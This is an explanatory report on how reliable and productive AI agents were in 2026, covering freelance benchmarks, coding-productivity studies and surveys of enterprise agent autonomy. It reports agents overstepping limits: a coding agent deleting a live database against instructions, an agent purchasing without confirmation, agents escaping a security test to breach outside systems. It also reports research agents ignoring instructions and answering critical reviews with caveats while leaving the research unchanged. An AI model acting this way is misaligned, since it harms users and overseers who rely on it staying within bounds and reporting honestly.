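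The Remote Labor Index tests agents on a much wider range of jobs, using 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. The projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, or about 25 hours each. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

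Import AI (2026), a newsletter by an Anthropic co-founder, reports that the best automation rate rose from 2.5% at the benchmark's launch in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. Fable 5 achieved the 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. The previous leader, Opus 4.6, had reached 4.17%, even though METR put its time horizon at about 12 hours. Some of the rise may be due to better scaffolding, which the Center for AI Safety says it used with the new models (reprinted in Human Progress' *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*).

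A sixfold rise in about nine months counts against any claim that agents are stuck near zero on paid work. But the automation rate is another average, so it doesn't show whether Fable 5 would succeed on the same projects a second time, or whether a client could tell in advance which ones to give it. A client who couldn't tell would have to inspect 100 finished projects to find the 16 that match a professional's work. The projects are also easier to hand over than most jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on this benchmark and two similar ones to go along with real usefulness. But they add that the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that even high scores would not mean agents could do a whole digital job.

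In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on work with no automatic grading. They found two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. They gave the central question of each paper to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, along with six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power and web access. The agent had to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The original authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded it as they would any submission.

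The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had proposed approaches much like those of the original authors. They then dismissed them after tests on small datasets that they had picked by hand or generated artificially, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with hours to spare and more than half of the model budget unspent.

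Kirgis and colleagues had told the agents to get reviews from other AI systems as they worked. Over dozens of rounds of revision, those reviews never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats to the text instead of changing the research. Better predictability would not have helped here, because the agents already had warnings that their papers were weak and did not act on them. They also ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore, how often to get reviews and how long the paper could be, so both papers broke the conference's submission rules.

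The sample is only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kapoor and several of his colleagues also worked on the reliability study, so the two results don't come from independent teams. But when they repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the result was similar, with nearly all the same failures, so a fault in one model or scaffold is an unlikely explanation. The experiment is good evidence that agents in mid-2026 could not reliably do this kind of research in six days, though it can't show how often they would succeed on a larger set of questions.

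Other developers have reported successes at the same kind of work. The Japanese company Sakana AI, for example, submitted three papers by its AI Scientist system for blind review at a 2025 workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues reply that generating papers costs little, so a developer can submit many and report only the ones that succeed. Reviewers are also inconsistent. NeurIPS has twice had two committees assess the same papers, and the results implied that a second review would reject about half of the accepted papers. An acceptance shows that an agent can sometimes produce a paper that passes, but not how often, which a user needs to know when deciding whether to delegate.

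Software has a similar gap between passing a check and satisfying an expert. METR saw unaided agents write working code that a maintainer would find unfinished. This matters for autonomy because someone has to notice what is missing and then supply it.

### Agents that do more than they should

An agent can also complete its task and do damage along the way. In 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, made a purchase without the required user confirmation. Rabanser and colleagues argue that tests of compliance and severity would have revealed these weaknesses before release. That is plausible but easier to say in hindsight, and their own safety results come from a limited setting. On τ-bench they checked four kinds of rule, such as verifying a customer's identity and refunding the right amount. Wrong charges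 and refunds were the most common problem, and recent models committed far fewer violations of all kinds.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to stay inside a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. OpenAI later paused some of its training after incidents involving its agents.

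Capable agents can therefore be undependable by doing too much as well as too little, and the usual way of checking their work is poorly suited to catching the extra actions. If the shop's coding agent fixes the tax bug but also changes customer records it was told to leave alone, the pull request may contain a good fix and no trace of the other change. The programmer would need a record of everything the agent did, or would have to limit its access in advance.

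## Why does more AI-written code not bring as much more finished software?

Writing code is only one stage of making software. People also have to decide what to build, then review, test and release the changes, and AI has sped up these other stages much less. Developers who adopt AI agents therefore write far more code but finish only slightly more software. It is still disputed how much these other stages limit output, mainly because staff at Anthropic now merge about eight times as much code as they did before 2025.

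### The bottleneck formula

Suppose coding is a share *s* of the work on a piece of software, and AI makes it *g* times faster while everything else takes as long as before. A job that used to take one unit of time now takes 1 − *s* for the other work and *s*/*g* for the coding, so

speedup of the whole = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*g*)

If coding is 30% of the work, doubling its speed makes the whole job only 1.18 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the job would be only 1.43 times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Gwern used the same arithmetic to argue that human approval limits how fast an automated process can run.

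The formula overestimates the time saved if AI adds to the other work. Suppose a job takes 100 hours, including 30 for coding and 15 for review. If AI halves the coding time but its code takes twice as long to review, the 15 hours saved on coding are spent on review, and the job still takes 100 hours.

The formula can also underestimate the gain from faster coding, because it assumes that every product needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. When code is quick to write, a team might build three rough versions of a feature instead of spending a week debating the design.

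### Finished work at 718 firms

Chen and Stratton's records come from Jellyfish, a company whose software shows managers what their engineering teams are doing. The records cover January 2021 to March 2026 and include code changes and entries in issue trackers, where teams list their tasks.

Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton used a staggered form of difference-in-differences, which measures each firm's change from its own adoption date. If one firm adopts agents in March and another in September, the second firm's output from March to August shows roughly what would have happened to the first without agents. If the first firm's pull requests rise from 100 to 130 a month over that period and the second's from 100 to 107, the estimated effect is 23 pull requests a month. From September, the first firm must be compared with one that still hasn't adopted agents.

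After adopting agents, firms added 30% more lines of code, made 20% more commits (saved sets of changes) and opened 23% more pull requests. Older AI assistants had raised these measures by 12%, 9% and 5%. Of these smaller increases, only the rise in commits was statistically significant.

Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting resolved issues, which teams close once the code is running in the live product, and completed epics, which are whole projects or features. Both rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but neither increase was statistically significant, and the data rule out an increase in output of more than 12%. These counts would miss growth in output if each issue had become bigger, so Chen and Stratton also used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue. The average predicted time did not change.

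These results do not rule out some pass-through, the share of a gain at one stage of work that reaches the finished product. If coding is 30% of the work and becomes 1.3 times as fast, the bottleneck formula predicts only about 7% more output, which is consistent with the data. So we would expect a result like this even if AI did not make review harder.

But review does seem to have become harder. After firms adopted agents, a larger share of code changes needed revision. According to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, Chen and Stratton also found that reviewers left 35% more comments on each pull request and that the share of employees who review code rose by 14%. The average time to review and merge a pull request rose by 49%, from 7.03 days to 10.48. If firms open 23% more pull requests and each stays open 49% longer, about 1.8 times as many are open at once. A pull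 request may sit untouched for most of those ten days, though, so the 49% doesn't measure how many more hours reviewers spent.

### From lines of code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, traced AI's effect through to published software. They combined public data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub with usage records from its owner, Microsoft. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The table gives the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption for three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, supervised agents work alongside the developer in real time, and autonomous agents take a task and return a finished pull request.

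| Outcome | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured |

The study's headline figures, about 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases, are roughly the sums of these rows. The total for releases may be too low because it includes nothing for autonomous agents, which cannot publish a release themselves. But the 20% for supervised agents comes almost entirely from people who adopted Claude Code and published 29% more releases. Those who adopted Codex or GitHub's own agent showed no detectable increase. Demirer and colleagues suggest that Claude Code's users may be more sophisticated programmers who would gain more from any tool.

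Developers may also try new tools when they are already busy, which would make any tool appear to increase their output. Demirer and colleagues tested this by applying the same method to two products without AI features. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, a tool for packaging software, raised them by about 23%, so busy periods can't explain most of the 109% rise among people who adopted supervised agents.

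To explain why the gains shrink at each stage, Demirer and colleagues model every stage as a combination of the previous stage's output and human effort. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor *A* and the human effort stays the same, then

gain at this stage = (θ · *A*^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is how heavily the stage depends on the previous one. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. It is zero for left and right shoes, where extra left shoes are useless, and high for butter and margarine. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so more of one input does little to make up for a shortage of the other.

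With these values, ρ is −3. If AI could produce unlimited code, *A*^ρ would fall to zero and the gain at the next stage would be a factor of 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.59. Applying the formula again at each of the four later stages reduces the gain to about 9% more releases, which is the most that better code writing alone could achieve in this model.

Developers who adopted supervised agents published 20% more releases and opened 65% more pull requests. The model predicts about 20% more pull requests for a tool that only writes code. Demirer and colleagues infer that agents also help at later stages, for example by summarising changes for the reviewer, and that the gap between code and releases may narrow as agents take on more of the work. They treat the fitted values as suggestive only. The model uses the same θ and σ for every stage, and it assumes that developers can't shift the time they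 save on coding to the work that is holding them up.

CircleCI, which sells software for building and testing code automatically, has reported a similar gap. According to an O'Reilly article, it analysed 28 million automated runs and found that activity had risen by 59%, while activity on the main branch, the shared version of a team's code, had fallen by 7% for the median team. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a few very active teams could raise the total without any change in the median team's activity.

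### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the results using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

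AI may not account for all of that rise. When He and colleagues compared each developer with their own earlier output and with coworkers in the same month, output was 1.46 times as high with AI. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, put the average gain at about 14% and 18%, and neither was significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate the effect because they attribute the company's steep rise in early 2026 to the time period rather than to AI. They are more confident that AI raised output than they are about the size of the increase.

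They also regard the company as close to a best case. It had many new projects and put no limit on AI spending. The average developer's monthly Claude Code bill rose from $42 to $856 in nine months. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the rise was not statistically significant. This fits METR's first trial, in which AI slowed developers down on old code they knew well.

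Engineers apparently did not split their work into smaller pieces to meet the company's pull request target, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Developers opened 2.1 times as many pull requests for new features and 2.6 times as many for bug fixes, though some of those fixes may have repaired faults in AI-written code. The study by He and colleagues did not measure what the extra code was worth.

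The study also does not show whether practice or better models produced the gains, which grew from 1.5 times after three months of use to 2 times after nine. He and colleagues tested for a jump after each new model's release, but they found one just as large after a made-up release date in August 2025. Demirer and colleagues have slightly better evidence that newer models produced the gains. Among the earliest adopters of Claude Code, the gain fell, levelled off for months, and then rose sharply after Claude Opus 4.5 came out.

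The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier volume, partly because more people were writing code, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level. The company coped mainly by automating review. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Given the higher volume, this means that the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose to only about 1.7 times its earlier level, slightly more than the increase in reviewers. The typical reviewer commented about as often as before but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without commenting.

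None of this visibly harmed the code. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures would miss outages and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. There is some evidence of such problems elsewhere. According to the blogger Dubach, DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, has linked AI adoption to both faster delivery and greater instability.

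The firms in Chen and Stratton's study had more pull requests waiting for review, whereas this company merged many of its pull requests with little or no human review. Even so, its doubling was in merged code, not finished features.

### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers merged eight times as many lines of code per person per day as in earlier years. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code by May, and the median respondent in a poll of 130 research staff reported producing about four times as much with AI. The 80% share is weak evidence of a speedup because, as Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being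 written by AIs?* explains, nobody knows how to convert the share of code that AI writes into a speedup for engineers.

Kwa's estimate that coding agents multiply researchers' output by about 2.5 starts from the eightfold figure. Kwa first uses the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic model of output that needs more than one input:

*Y* = *q*ₙ^β · *q*ₒ^(1−β)

*Y* is research output, *q*ₙ is the amount of code, *q*ₒ is the amount of everything else, such as planning experiments and interpreting results, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. In this model, people who divide their time sensibly spend the same share of it on coding however fast coding becomes, because the higher speed exactly offsets the falling value of each extra line. They therefore spend as long as before on other work. If AI doesn't speed that work up, *q*ₒ stays the same and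 only the amount of code changes. When code output grows by a factor *M*, the uplift *U* is

*U* = *Y* with AI / *Y* without AI = *M*^β

With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, *U* is the square root of 8, or about 2.83. Kwa asked people what value of β seemed reasonable, and 0.5 is roughly the median of their answers. The result depends heavily on β. If researchers had spent only 30% of their time coding, the uplift would be 8^0.3, or about 1.87.

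Kwa also shows that coding and other work cannot be strict complements, like left and right shoes. Suppose each research result needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work, and each takes half of a researcher's time. If AI made coding instantaneous, she could do twice as much of the other work and would need only twice as much code. In general, code output could grow by at most a factor of 1/(1 − β), which is 2 here, so it could not have grown eightfold. The bottleneck formula assumes the same fixed proportions, so it cannot fully describe Anthropic, provided that a line of code does as much as it used to and researchers write only code they need.

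Between strict complements and Cobb-Douglas there are many possible degrees of substitution, but the estimated uplift hardly depends on which is right.

| Elasticity of substitution | Required speedup of coding | Time spent coding with AI | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

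If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers write eight times as much of it only if coding has become extremely fast, which frees a lot of time for everything else. If it is a good substitute, a smaller speedup is enough because they choose to spend more time coding. The uplift is similar in both cases. Kwa rules out the top row because he thinks it implausible that Anthropic's researchers spend only 3.5% of their time coding.

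### Verbose code and barely useful code

Kwa's calculation treats a new line of code as equal to an old one. One of his two main reasons for doubting this is that AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and their pull requests added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines with it (95% confidence interval). Kwa's central estimate, which he calls "sketchy", is 1.83. Dividing the eightfold rise in code by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise, which lowers the uplift to about 2. He doubts that wordiness explains much more, because Anthropic's code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, to 5.8 times a quarter later. He has seen no sign that the newest models are much wordier than earlier ones.

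The extra code may also be barely useful. METR calls this kind of task substitution "Cadillac tasks". For example, Kwa's colleagues at METR have had AI diagram every dependency in a project and redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. Kwa partly accounts for this by assuming that AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code, which lowers the estimated uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. But he still assumes in his models that researchers spend their time where it helps research most, and he concedes that people may write more code than they need because writing it with AI is fun.

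Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, thinks these problems could invalidate the argument. If AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and roughly half of it has little value, he says, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times than eight times. The Cobb-Douglas uplift would then be the square root of 2.5, or about 1.6. Kwa considers an uplift below 2 unlikely, but Anthropic holds the data needed to settle the question.

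### Anthropic's pace of progress

Anthropic's assessments of its overall progress have been more modest. In April 2026 it wrote that AI's contribution was "well short of" a sustained doubling of the company's pace and came mostly from faster engineering rather than better research judgement. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic said the model was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers and did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI.

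AI progress depends on computing power as well as labour, so a large uplift for researchers can mean a smaller one for the company. Kwa cites a rough formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. An uplift of 2.83 for researchers would speed up progress by 2.83^0.55, or about 1.8 times, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. Anthropic has not published how it measures its pace, so outsiders can't tell whether this explains the difference.

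The company's pace may also have changed since those assessments. If AI accounts for 80% of the doubling that METR estimated in October, then AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate, the same as in Kwa's calculation. Both figures are very uncertain, so the match may be a coincidence.

### Can both sets of results be right?

In both Kwa's estimate and the studies of ordinary developers, much of the gain is lost between writing code and producing something valuable, though they differ on how much. Even Kwa estimates that eight times as much code yields only about 2.5 times as much research.

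Demirer and colleagues found a far greater loss. Developers who adopted supervised agents changed 8.4 times as many lines of code, an increase similar to that of Anthropic's engineers, but opened only 1.65 times as many pull requests and published 1.2 times as many releases. If Anthropic's lines of code are worth as little as those, Kwa's estimate is much too high. In Kwa's model, the elasticity of 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues fitted would also mean that coding at Anthropic had become about 270 times faster, which is hard to believe.

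But the two elasticities don't measure quite the same thing. Kwa lets researchers move their time from coding to other work, whereas Demirer and colleagues hold human effort at the later stages fixed. The line counts aren't equivalent either, because Anthropic counts only code its staff merged, while the GitHub figure covers all changes, including those nobody used.

Research code may also go through fewer stages before it is useful. An engineer at the shop has to get a tax fix through review, testing and release before any customer benefits. A researcher who writes a script to analyse an experiment can use the result that afternoon, even if nobody else runs the script. This would make the loss smaller at an AI company than at most software firms, but nobody has measured whether it does.

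Timing also explains part of the difference. Chen and Stratton's data end in March 2026 and cover five years of steadily improving tools. Most of Anthropic's increase came in the first half of 2026, when its staff could also use a new model before its public release. The studies of ordinary firms therefore contain little evidence about the tools behind the eightfold figure.

### If AI takes over review

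The bottleneck formula implies that automating review would help more if AI had already automated coding. Suppose again that coding is 30% of the work and review is 15%. Automating review alone would make the whole job 18% faster. If coding already took no time, automating review would make the job 27% faster, raising the total speedup from 1.43 times to 1.82 times. If AI could do 90% of the work in no time, the job would be ten times as fast. Each stage that AI takes over increases the benefit of automating the next, so we should expect growing pressure to remove people from the remaining stages.

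Demirer told MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* that developers can now do in minutes what used to take a day, and the article says the researchers expect better AI to ease the later bottlenecks too. In their model, review disappears only when AI's output no longer needs it, and output that needs review but does not get it is worth nothing. The company in He and colleagues' study evidently does not see unreviewed code that way, since it merged nearly a third of its pull requests without human review.

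Other people also seem to be checking AI-written code less. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that 79% of merged pull requests that people had written with AI drew no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors who owned little of the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traces of AI, and the typical rate for AI-written ones was eight percentage points lower. That gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, so it seems to come from a minority of very prolific contributors. Among the paper's "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about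 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

An AI reviewer could replace some of this lost scrutiny, but only if it notices mistakes that the coding agent missed. Suppose the shop's agent submits ten faulty changes and an AI reviewer catches 80% of faults, so two get through. If five of the ten faults come from a misunderstanding of the refund rules that the reviewer shares, it catches none of those and four of the other five, so six get through. The agent's own tests would also miss the faults from the shared misunderstanding, so a company could see good results from automated review for months before it learned which case it was in.

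Even if automated review were perfect, new software would still need to find users. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in the main app stores. Apple's store received between 30,000 and 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. But the new apps together attracted no more ratings in their first three months than before, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. The number of new Chrome extensions also rose, while their total downloads continued to fall. The extra apps may be poor, or people may have no more time to discover and use them. Demirer and colleagues could not tell which, and they did not cover software that companies build for their own use, where finding users is less of a problem.

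## How far have companies handed work over to agents?

Companies have given agents a lot of work, but few let them act without approval. In a 2026 McKinsey survey, 40% of respondents at large companies said their employer was running agents at scale in at least one part of the business. In another survey, only 10% of senior leaders said their company let agents carry out decisions across several parts of the business without a person's approval.

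Reported adoption rates vary widely because surveys ask about four different things: using AI, piloting an agent, running one at scale, and letting one act alone. A shop uses AI if its programmer asks a chatbot about a bug. It is piloting an agent if she tries one on a few bugs, and running it at scale if every bug report goes to the agent first. The agent has permission to act alone only if it can merge its own fixes.

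The US Census Bureau surveys firms every two weeks, and the consultant Kent Applied tabulates the results on its page *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) presents the McKinsey survey. The consultancy Deloitte published a survey about agents in August 2026. In November, the Indian IT company Tata Consultancy Services (TCS, 2026) published one that covers permission. In the table, large firms are those with annual revenue above $1 billion.

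| What the survey measured | Result | Who answered, and when | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any use of AI in the past two weeks | 25.0% | US firms with employees, to 1 November 2026 | Census data from Kent Applied |
| Experimenting with agents or piloting them | 33% at large firms, 37% at smaller ones | 1,719 people in 97 countries, May to June 2026 | Tinkoff and colleagues |
| Running agents at scale in at least one function | 40% at large firms, 22% at smaller ones | The same people | Tinkoff and colleagues |
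| Running coordinated groups of agents across many workflows | 15% of firms that had at least begun a pilot | 501 US leaders, April to June 2026 | Deloitte |
| Letting agents carry out decisions without approval in several functions | 10% | 1,333 senior leaders in 25 countries, published November 2026 | TCS |

McKinsey, Deloitte and TCS sell help with adopting AI, so they benefit if readers believe that AI is valuable and that most companies are not ready for it. Their figures for both success and unreadiness therefore call for some caution. The Census Bureau has no such interest, but its regular question does not cover agents separately.

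### Any use of AI

The Census Bureau sends each round of its survey to about 200,000 businesses, according to Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Until November 2025, it asked whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks about use in any business function, so a plumbing firm that drafts its adverts with a chatbot would count. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share answering yes rose from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% by February 2026. Most of the surge in a chart that joins the two series therefore comes from the change in wording.

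Under the new question, the share of all firms using AI rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in early October. The bureau then replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question to comply with an executive order. The next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new term does not seem to have confused many firms.

In September 2025 Apollo Global Management, an investment firm, published a chart of the old series in which large companies' use of AI appeared to fall from about 14% to 12%. Willison, a programmer who had used that chart himself, redrew it with the latest data. By October 2026 the six-survey average for large companies was 40.7%. Because the survey question changed, their use can't be tracked through late 2025, but it rose throughout 2026, so the dip was either brief or noise.

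Other surveys produce much higher figures because they count different things. The Census Bureau counts each firm once, regardless of its size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but 32% when it weighted firms by their number of employees. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, the share was between 50% and 60%. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) estimates, based on workers' own reports, that about 41% of people used generative AI for work in November 2025. Some of them work for firms that have not officially adopted it.

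Some samples also overrepresent businesses that are keen to use AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, showing that more than half of the businesses on the platform paid for an AI product in September 2026. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers a survey of 2,473 graduates of a Goldman Sachs training programme for small businesses, who are not typical owners.

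None of these figures measures how much work AI does. In the Census working paper, 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, and 66% used it only to assist people with tasks. Only 18% of the Goldman Sachs graduates used agents, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses*.

### From pilots to scale

In McKinsey's survey, the share of respondents at large firms who said their employer was scaling agents rose from 27% in 2025 to 40% in 2026. Most of the rise came from companies that had already been trying agents. The share experimenting or piloting fell from 43% to 33%, while the share with no agents fell only from 30% to 27%. At smaller firms, the share scaling agents rose only from 21% to 22%, and 41% of respondents said their firm used none.

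A company can count as scaling agents even if only one department does so. No more than 12% of all respondents reported agents at scale in any one business function. McKinsey also surveys people rather than companies, and they are not a random sample, so the 13-point rise is better evidence of the direction of change than of the exact level.

Deloitte's 15% figure is lower partly because its top category is much stricter, requiring agents that work together across many workflows and functions. Another 43% of leaders said their companies were expanding agents across functions, and 42% were still testing a few or had a few deployments under way. News Anyway summarised this as adoption having "stalled at the experimentation stage" for the vast majority of US companies, but the 43% had moved beyond experimenting. Deloitte also surveyed only organisations that were at least piloting agents, so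 the 15% would be lower if the sample included companies with no agents.

The leaders named three main obstacles to scaling: data that agents cannot reach in one place (72%), being unable to trust and govern agents (70%), and the cost and complexity of connecting them to existing systems (67%). Only the second is directly about reliability. In the shop, even an agent that never made a mistake would be stuck if the refund rules were in one system, the orders were in another and the exceptions were known only to a manager. TCS found the same difficulty in its survey, where 44% of leaders said important information stays inside individual departments or is scattered across documents, according to Sostav, a Russian trade publication.

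Most companies also add agents to existing processes instead of redesigning the work around them. A computer systems architect at a healthcare company told Deloitte that redesign was too expensive because a project had to show a return within three to six months. Only 16% of the leaders said their business processes were prepared for agents, and another 5% said they were highly prepared. Even at companies in Deloitte's top category, the share was 46%.

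The number of agents a company has can also be misleading. Lazzaro (2026), in *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons*, interviewed executives at companies that ranked highly for their use of agents. Salesforce, which also sells agents, cut its own from hundreds to a few that it expected to bring specific benefits. The chief information officer of Kyndryl, a technology services company, said it had spent its first year counting agents and learned little from the number. The mining company Freeport-McMoRan started with repetitive, high-volume, data-rich work. Its agents processed about $500 million of invoices for one product line in six months, which the company says saved a significant amount of money. These accounts come from executives describing their own projects, but they show how a company can use agents more seriously while cutting their number.

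### Who lets agents act alone?

The 10% in the TCS survey are companies that let agents make decisions without approval "across multiple functions or business areas". Gadgets Magazine's *EXECUTIVES LIKE AI'S PRODUCTIVITY BOOST, BUT FEW TRUST IT TO ACT* (2026) leaves out this phrase, which makes it seem that the other 90% require approval for everything. A company whose agents answer customer emails unsupervised but do nothing else alone would be among the 90%.

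The November 2026 study *51% of Executives Say Internal Barriers Hold AI Back More Than Technology*, by the payments news and research company PYMNTS, found that 89% of enterprises used agents, but 78% would limit them to reading company directories. Only 20% would let them complete tasks, with or without a person's approval.

PYMNTS often surveys small groups, so its figures are uncertain. *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* describes its May 2026 survey of 60 technology executives at US companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. None of the companies fully allowed agents to act autonomously. PYMNTS (2026) reports that 98.3% of product chiefs refused to give agents meaningful autonomy in August 2025, but only 63.3% did three months later. Those percentages match 59 and 38 people out of 60. Even with samples that small, the difference is too large to be due to chance, but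 it may reflect a change of mood more than a change in what agents were allowed to do.

One large survey seems to contradict this. Avanade, an IT consultancy, had the research firm Vanson Bourne survey 3,600 managers at companies with revenue above $500 million. According to Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026), more than half said the AI their teams used could act within defined rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without approval.

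The definitions explain much of the difference. Avanade's figure combines two levels of autonomy and covers five kinds of AI, including robotic process automation, which mostly follows fixed scripts and has run without supervision for years. For generative AI, the two levels together came to 54%, but only 19% of managers said it completed defined processes end to end without routine approval, according to The Tribune's *Indian companies trust AI with greater autonomy*. Another 29% said their organisations required explicit approval before it acted. The managers were describing their own teams, so the 19% figure is compatible with 10% of companies allowing agents to act alone in several functions.

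Avanade's results also suggest that more AI output goes unchecked than companies formally permit. 45% of managers believed that their staff used AI output without checking it for accuracy or suitability. Among companies that had deployed AI quickly, 25% reported losing visibility or control over it, or losing track of what agents had permission to do. A company can therefore require approval on paper but supervise little in practice, much as some software teams now merge AI-written code that nobody has reviewed.

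Surveys with commercial sponsors are more persuasive when the result is inconvenient for the sponsor. In a survey by CrewAI, which sells software for building agents, 65% of 500 senior executives said their organisations already used agents (Digital Commerce 360, 2026). By contrast, a July 2025 survey of 603 leaders found that only 6% of companies fully trusted agents to run their core business processes (Fortune, 2025). Its sponsors, Amazon Web Services and the automation software company Workato, had no obvious reason to want such a low figure. But it asked about full trust in core processes, a stricter test than the one in the TCS survey, so the two surveys are not evidence that trust rose from 6% to 10%.

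In some industries, having a person approve an agent's actions is also cheaper than letting the agent act alone. Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* points out that a regulated company must log every action an agent takes by itself and be able to defend it to an auditor. Forrester calls this a "trust tax" and considers it too high at present. Even the Bank of New York, one of the regulated companies furthest ahead, has not yet gotten the full value it expected from agents.

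### Two much-quoted failure rates

The claim that 95% of AI pilots fail comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report by Project NANDA, a group at MIT's Media Lab. The group reviewed about 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations, and collected 153 survey responses from senior leaders at industry conferences. It concluded that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI.

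The failure rate depends on whether it is a percentage of all organisations or only of those that ran a pilot. For AI tools built for a specific business task, the report estimated that 60% of organisations had looked into one, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into successful use. It counted a tool as successful if users or executives described a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. The 95% therefore includes the 80% of organisations that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, about one in four succeeded, a failure rate of about 75%. The report also said that only 5% of pilots were producing large gains, which encouraged readers to mistake the 95% for the failure rate of pilots.

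General chatbots did much better in the report's figures, with about 40% of organisations putting them into use. The results also rely on interviews rather than company accounts, and companies that bought a tool in early 2025 had little time to see a return. The 95% figure is therefore poor evidence of how often pilots fail. Later surveys give better support to the broader finding that most companies see no clear return.

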